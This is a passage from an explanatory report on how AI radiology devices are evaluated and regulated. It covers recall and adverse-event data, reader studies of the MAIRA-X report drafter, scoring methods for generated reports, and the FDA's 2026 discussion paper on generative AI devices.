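| Device | Cleared | Months since clearance | AI devices recalled by that age |
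|---|---|---|---|
| Rib fracture | December 2024 | 24 | 4.9% |
| Aortic dissection | May 2025 | 18 | 4.2% |
| Eleven abdominal findings | January 2026 | 11 | 3.1% |
| Second device for several findings | February 2026 | 10 | 2.8% |

The last column adds up to 15%, or 0.15 expected recalls across the four devices. If these devices were recalled at the same rate as other AI devices, there would be an 86% chance of seeing no recalls. If their recall rate were five times as high, the chance would still be nearly half. A clean record would be even weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because standalone software is recalled less often than AI devices in general and hospitals don't install a device on the day the FDA clears it.

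Hardian considers three explanations for the lack of reports on standalone AI: nobody uses the products, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It settles on the last. Lack of use is an unlikely explanation for products in wide use, and the Emory results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the products never fail. Another possible explanation is that many errors of triage software are harmless because a radiologist reads the scan anyway, but MAUDE data can't show how many errors are harmless and how many go unrecognized.

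### What a fair comparison would need

The records would first have to show whether a device uses a narrow model or an adapted foundation model. MAUDE has no field for this, and neither does the FDA's list of AI devices. The device name may not help, because a report that gives only "BriefCase-Triage" could concern any of several diseases and either a narrow version or one built on CARE1. A useful field would record whether the device is built on a foundation model and, if so, that model's name and version. Investigators could then group reports about devices from different vendors that share a base model, and check whether problems began after an update.

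Comparing failure rates between imaging devices requires knowing how many scans each device has read, as well as how many failures were reported. Usage counts also matter when judging whether a single device has become riskier, as with the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. According to Reuters, the FDA had received eight reports on it in about three years before Acclarent, the company that sold it, announced in 2021 that it now used AI. The FDA has received at least 100 since then, or roughly nine times as many a year, with at least 10 people injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and one of the lawsuits alleges that the product was safer before the change. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns it, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury. The reports alone can't show whether the risk went up, because a ninefold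 rise in the number of operations would have the same effect. For the same reason, *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a 2026 study of heart devices, warns against comparing products using MAUDE, the FDA's database of these reports. It adds that products differ in their time on the market and in how readily their makers report.

An invented example shows how scan counts could reverse a comparison:

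| | Narrow device | Adapted foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 5 |
| Scans read | 4,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Reports per million scans | 5 | 10 |

The adapted device has a quarter as many reports but twice the rate. Its five reports are compatible with a true rate of 3 to 23 per million, so the difference could be due to chance.

European rules go further by requiring manufacturers to prepare regular safety reports that include sales figures and, where practicable, how often customers use the device. Regulators and notified bodies can see these reports for a triage device, but the public generally can't.

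Adjusting for the number of scans doesn't correct for differences in how readily manufacturers look for and report problems. Hardian found that the Swedish maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning system, had reported small issues more than 90 times, and that HeartFlow regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives. These reports make both companies look worse in MAUDE than a competitor that never checks. Babic and colleagues similarly note that the makers of the two products at the top of their list may just be more diligent.

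The only way around this is to confirm what was wrong with the patients, whether or not anyone complained. Investigators would sample scans, including some that neither the device nor the radiologist marked as abnormal, and check them against later scans, operations or a second expert reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 90% sensitivity, they would need about 435 scans showing the disease for each device, or about 17,400 scans per device if 2.5% of scans show it. They would also need several vendors for each type of device, since a study of one narrow device and one adapted device would mostly measure differences between the two companies.

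Hospitals could investigate serious cases more closely. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that they review AI failures as they already review unexpected deaths and complications. They would reconstruct each case, classify the failure and follow up on the remedy. The reviews would include near misses and cases where the AI's role is uncertain but plausible. The missed dissection case would qualify, but only if someone checked whether the device had raised an alert.

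The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry already collects some of the data needed to compare narrow and adapted devices. If it also recorded each device's base model, researchers could compare how often the two types disagree with radiologists per thousand scans. They would still have to find out separately whether the device or the radiologist was right.

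## Models that draft whole radiology reports

Triage and detection devices choose from a short list of answers, but software that drafts a radiology report can write almost anything. Nobody can therefore list its possible outputs in advance and test each one, regardless of how its developer trained it.

### From an X-ray to a paragraph

Most report-drafting software uses a vision-language model, which combines a network that processes images with a language model that generates text. The image network divides the X-ray into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. A connecting network converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model also receives any text that comes with the X-ray, such as the reason for ordering it. It then calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the draft and repeats until the report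 is finished.

MAIRA-X, a research model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, drafts chest X-ray reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) report developing it with 2.4 million chest X-ray studies from 744,860 patients. The model can also take the previous X-ray and report, which lets it write that a collapsed lung has improved. Its data cover only chest X-rays, but its output is very broad. The team says that specialist models like this one consistently beat general medical models at writing chest X-ray reports, though it has an interest in that claim because it developed one.

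A draft can leave out a finding, invent one, put it on the wrong side or state it with the wrong certainty, such as "pneumonia" where the image supports only "possible pneumonia". It can also invent a comparison with an earlier scan. FDA slides on assessing generative AI show a chest X-ray with the prompt "Generate a radiology report for the provided chest x-ray". The clinician's report on that X-ray calls the fluid around the right lung "unchanged", presumably because the clinician had seen an earlier scan. A model that receives only one X-ray can't determine whether anything has changed, but it may still write "unchanged" because the word is common in radiology reports.

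Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurately a model answers a fixed yes-or-no question. A draft report mentions some findings, omits others and may include some that aren't on any preset list, so it is unclear what to count as a true negative. An auditor can still calculate both figures for a single finding, such as pneumothorax, but they don't measure the accuracy of the rest of the report.

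A model can also write different drafts for the same X-ray, because many language models pick each word partly at random. Suppose one model always finds the same 160 of 200 small pneumothoraces and misses the other 40, while a second model finds each of the 200 in 80% of runs. If the auditor ran the test once, both would have a sensitivity of about 80%. Only repeated runs would show that the second model's answer for a given patient depends on chance. A developer can remove this randomness by having the model always pick the most probable word, but slightly rewording the request could still change the draft.

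### Comparing a draft with a radiologist's report

The cheapest way to score a draft is to count the words it shares with a radiologist's report. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides twice its length by the total number of words in the two texts. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is a small left pneumothorax":

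| Draft | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| "There is a small right pneumothorax" | 0.83 |
| "Small pneumothorax on the left" | 0.36 |

The draft with the wrong side scores more than twice as high as the correct one.

Another method extracts findings from both reports and compares them. CheXpert, a widely used program, labels 14 findings in each report. It would correctly give the second draft full marks, but it would also give them to the first, because its labels don't record which side a finding is on. Developers can add more labels. Sharma's team did this for medical tubes and catheters, using a language model to extract each one's type, position and change since the last scan. The results showed that MAIRA-X was weak at recognizing misplaced tubes. Only 7.7% of the tubes and catheters in the data were misplaced, so an average over all of them would mostly hide the problem, even though a misplaced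 tube may need correcting immediately.

### Counting errors by hand

For their main test, Sharma and colleagues asked nine radiologists to review reports on 600 chest X-ray studies, without knowing whether MAIRA-X or a radiologist had written them. Three of the nine reviewed each study. They marked an error as critical if it might affect the patient's care or needed a call to the doctor. After excluding incomplete reviews, the team had results for 561 studies:

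| | Radiologists' reports | MAIRA-X drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences needing no change | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Reports needing no change | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| Reports with something left out | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Reports with a wrong sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Reports with a critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| The same, after senior radiologists rechecked critical errors | 1.2% | 3.1% |

The choice of row makes a big difference. Measured per sentence, the model looks almost as good as the radiologists, but that figure presumably leaves out omissions, since only sentences in the report can be corrected. Omissions account for most of the gap between the two sets of reports.

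The model compares less well with radiologists in the last row than in the paper's abstract, which uses the figures from the row above. Reviewers often disagreed, and only one of the three had noticed more than 80% of the errors. The three most senior radiologists therefore rechecked every case with a reported critical error and decided by majority. They confirmed a larger share of the critical errors in the drafts than in the radiologists' reports, so the ratio of the drafts' critical error rate to the radiologists' rose from 1.5 to 2.6.

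About 60% of the 600 studies showed at least one tube or catheter, compared with about 21% in the half of the sample chosen to match ordinary use. Tubes and catheters make a report harder to write, so both error rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. But all the reviewed studies came from one Mayo Clinic site, and rates elsewhere could be higher.

Other studies report quite different figures. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The AI reports had slightly more invented findings (11.3% against 9.7%) and slightly more missed findings (18.5% against 17.8%). Readers rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports, so an AI acceptance rate means little unless it is compared with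 the radiologists' rate.

The scoring rule can also raise a score considerably. In *CPVB-RG* (2026), three radiologists assessed drafts for 135 chest X-rays and judged 89.6% "overall correct". That total includes the 60.7% that were completely correct and others that were partially correct, with minor omissions.

### Letting a language model do the grading

Radiologists' time is expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model to compare a draft with a reference report and list the errors. *RadMatch* (2026) describes a grader that matches the two reports finding by finding. To check the grader, its developers planted up to seven errors in each test report and asked four radiologists to mark the errors they found. Two radiologists read each report.

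The radiologists logged 1,582 errors, of which 57% were invented findings, 14% were errors of certainty and 9% were omissions. These shares reflect the errors the developers planted, not the errors models usually make. The developers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged that way. Abdominal reports had more errors than chest reports (841 to 741) but fewer significant ones (198 to 262), so a grader that only counted errors would have wrongly ranked the abdominal reports as more dangerous.

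This test also limits how well any grader can do. The developers calculated that someone who knew the number of planted errors would score 0.70 for agreement with the radiologists' counts, where 1 means that both rank the reports identically. The radiologists agreed with one another about as well.

Innolitics has argued since 2024 for using language models as graders, with radiologists and engineers auditing the graders against an acceptance rate above 95%. Critical errors are rare enough that a grader of roughly that quality can still give a misleading error rate. Suppose 4.6% of drafts contain a critical error, and the grader catches 95% of those but wrongly marks 5% of the good drafts. The reported error rate would be 9.1%, and just over half of the marked drafts would be fine. Radiologists could correct most of this inaccuracy by checking the marked drafts, which is far less work than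 reading every draft.

### When the radiologist starts from a draft

All these methods score the draft, but the report that a radiologist edits and signs is what affects patients. In the rechecked figures for MAIRA-X, the critical error rate was 3.1% for drafts and 1.2% for reports written without the model. Radiologists would have to catch about three in five of the drafts' critical errors to match the lower rate, assuming they added none of their own. The edited reports might have an even lower rate, because a draft can mention something the radiologist would have overlooked.

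Radiologists might also do worse with a model's draft, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

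The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in some ways. The suggestions were simulated, and the readers chose a category rather than editing a text. A fluent paragraph may be more persuasive than a category, but the studies in the review didn't test that directly. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure over-reliance or reading time, and they warn that a radiologist may approve a draft without noticing what it leaves out.

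A good reader study would give radiologists drafts with known errors, including omissions, and compare their signed reports with reports they write unaided. It should also record how long they look at the images. Saving time on typing is a clear benefit, but a draft could also save time because the radiologist looks less carefully.

### Three designations and no clearance

In 2026 the FDA granted breakthrough designation to at least three products that draft radiology reports. The designation gives a company more contact with reviewers during development and priority when it applies to sell the device. The FDA grants it based on a device's promise. It isn't a finding that the device is safe and effective, and the company still needs clearance or another marketing authorization.

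Cognita Chest X-Ray received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation in March. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly the first generative model in radiology to receive the designation. Its maker cites preliminary internal data showing an 18% gain in reading efficiency and improvements in detection of 16% to 65%, depending on the finding. Aidoc's First Read followed in June. According to Imaging Technology News, it drafts text for chest X-rays and builds on the company's CARE foundation model, so Aidoc is extending the line of models it uses for alerts to report drafting.

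The third is Harrison.ai's reporting software, which the company announced in late November. The company reports in its press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. It also reports that, across 14 types of finding, the drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That is encouraging, but the release doesn't report how many abnormalities the drafts missed that a radiologist would have found, and both numbers are needed to judge whether the software is likely to help.

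There is no public sign that the FDA had cleared any of the three by early December 2026. Harrison.ai describes its product as for investigational use only. In September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device with generative AI. Clearance is far from certain, since only 16% of devices with a breakthrough designation have ever received marketing authorization, according to Harrison.ai's release. (Some of the rest are still in development, so the eventual share should be higher.)

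Whether the spokesperson's statement is true depends on what counts as a generative device. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model to talk to patients. Innolitics says the product follows a fixed protocol internally, which may be why the FDA doesn't count it as generative.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, published on 18 August 2026, is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that it doesn't set out what evidence companies should submit, so a company applying for clearance today can't rely on it. Covington expects formal policy to be months or years away, noting that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance followed only years later.

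The paper contains a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics's summary includes these examples:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
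| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A draft for a radiologist would probably rank low for independence, because the radiologist reviews it, but high for consequences, because it could omit a collapsed lung. The FDA is also considering whether the risk is greater when the user is a generalist rather than a specialist, according to Arnold & Porter. In that case, the same draft would be riskier if an emergency doctor acted on it before a radiologist signed it. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to its existing device classes.

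Testing before sale would have two stages. In the first, benchmarking, the company would run the device through large standard tests away from patients. The FDA lists ten areas to choose from, and several match ways a draft report can fail. They include whether the device expresses the right degree of certainty, takes measurements correctly, and gives the same answer on repeated runs. The American College of Radiology (ACR) had asked for similar tests in testimony to an FDA advisory committee, including tests of how often a model invents findings in real use and how consistent it is across similar cases.

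The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use stored patient data, a silent trial, actors playing patients, expert review of real cases or a prospective study. The MAIRA-X study combined stored data with expert review. The FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". By the median-clinician standard, MAIRA-X was somewhat worse than the radiologists whose reports it was compared with, and it is unclear whether the FDA would accept the difference. Lenz also criticizes the FDA for not discussing how companies should set their pass marks when the output varies.

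Sample size would also be a problem, and the FDA asks for advice on it. Suppose drafts and radiologists' reports both have critical errors 3% of the time. A company would need about 4,600 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of showing, with a 95% confidence interval, that drafts are worse by less than one percentage point. Comparing the two on the same scans could reduce this number. Aidoc needed only 280 scans for each finding on its abdominal device.

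The tests would cover the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to the paper, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA already takes this approach to triage devices. The approach makes even more sense for report drafting, because the instructions and earlier reports that a company gives the language model can change the draft without any change to the base model. But it leaves the FDA knowing little about the pretraining, a gap that the proposed device master files are meant to fill.

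### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA concedes that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual testing. It therefore asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for stronger monitoring. Companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real drafts, and watch for a decline in performance.

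Innolitics strongly favors shifting some of the evidence requirement from premarket studies to monitoring after sale. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also acknowledges that the change would save its clients money. Lenz is more doubtful because the FDA has been reluctant in practice to authorize devices on that basis, even though its guidance already accepts that data collected after sale can sometimes settle open questions.

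The trade works only if the monitoring happens. At an FDA advisory committee meeting, Dr. Dreyer said radiology has long used AI without an adequate way to monitor it, according to the FDA's summary. The hospital surveys and the sparse reports in MAUDE support this.

Careful monitoring can also be slow to detect a decline. Suppose a hospital checks 50 random drafts a month and the share with a critical error doubles from 3% to 6%. The expected number of bad drafts in the sample rises from 1.5 to 3, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The hospital would need to check roughly 300 drafts, or six months' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Repeating a large benchmark would detect a decline caused by an update much sooner, but it would miss one caused by new scanners or different patients.

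Report-drafting software has an advantage over a triage device because radiologists correct each draft before signing it, so a vendor could count the corrections with almost no extra work. But if radiologists trust the drafts too much, errors stay in the signed reports. The vendor would then see fewer corrections and might conclude that the model had improved.

### What the comments asked for

The more than 500 comments on the paper conflict, according to RAPS. They disagree mainly about who should be responsible and how much of the regulation needs to be new. Provider groups say developers should be responsible, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants a focus on specific tasks.

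These positions have been fairly stable. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in general, it received more than 100 comments. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules, as MedTech Dive reported.

Commenting on the discussion paper, Aidoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the paper's attention to monitoring. She said in an interview that standards are looser than they should be and that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

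### Going back to a fixed list

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what the software produces. DeepHealth's chest X-ray device uses a foundation model, but it marks suspected abnormalities on the image instead of writing about them. The FDA cleared it in 2026, while the three drafting products still have only designations.

A fixed list of findings makes testing manageable because an auditor can check each finding separately. If a report covers 14 findings and can call each one present, absent or uncertain, or not mention it, there are about 268 million possible reports, but an auditor needs only 14 sets of results to measure accuracy on each finding. The company then faces the usual problems of a device with many findings, such as false positives that accumulate across findings, but it can measure them.

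Restricting the output may not cost much accuracy either, since Moreno-Aguado and colleagues' classifiers outperformed the report writer built on the same base model.

Software can still turn the list of findings into prose. HOPPR's Presto tool takes findings from AI models chosen by the radiology practice and places them in each radiologist's report template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). If a tool like this inserts fixed phrases, an auditor can check the phrases once and then test the findings as usual. If a language model words the report, it could swap left and right or drop a "possible", so the auditor has to test the text as well.

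Many report templates contain standard sentences for normal results, such as "No fracture". If the AI models behind the draft look only at the lungs, that sentence may stay in the draft even though no model has checked the bones. The radiologist or the software would have to remove it. A safe design would leave blank anything that no model had assessed.

A fixed list also needs enough detail to be useful. A radiologist wants to know the side, size and position of a pneumothorax and whether it has grown, and each of these needs its own test. Leaving them out makes the list easier to audit but saves the radiologist less work. A fixed list also doesn't reduce over-reliance, since a radiologist can trust a short list as readily as a paragraph. The company would still need a reader study, as the FDA already requires for many devices that mark or diagnose disease.
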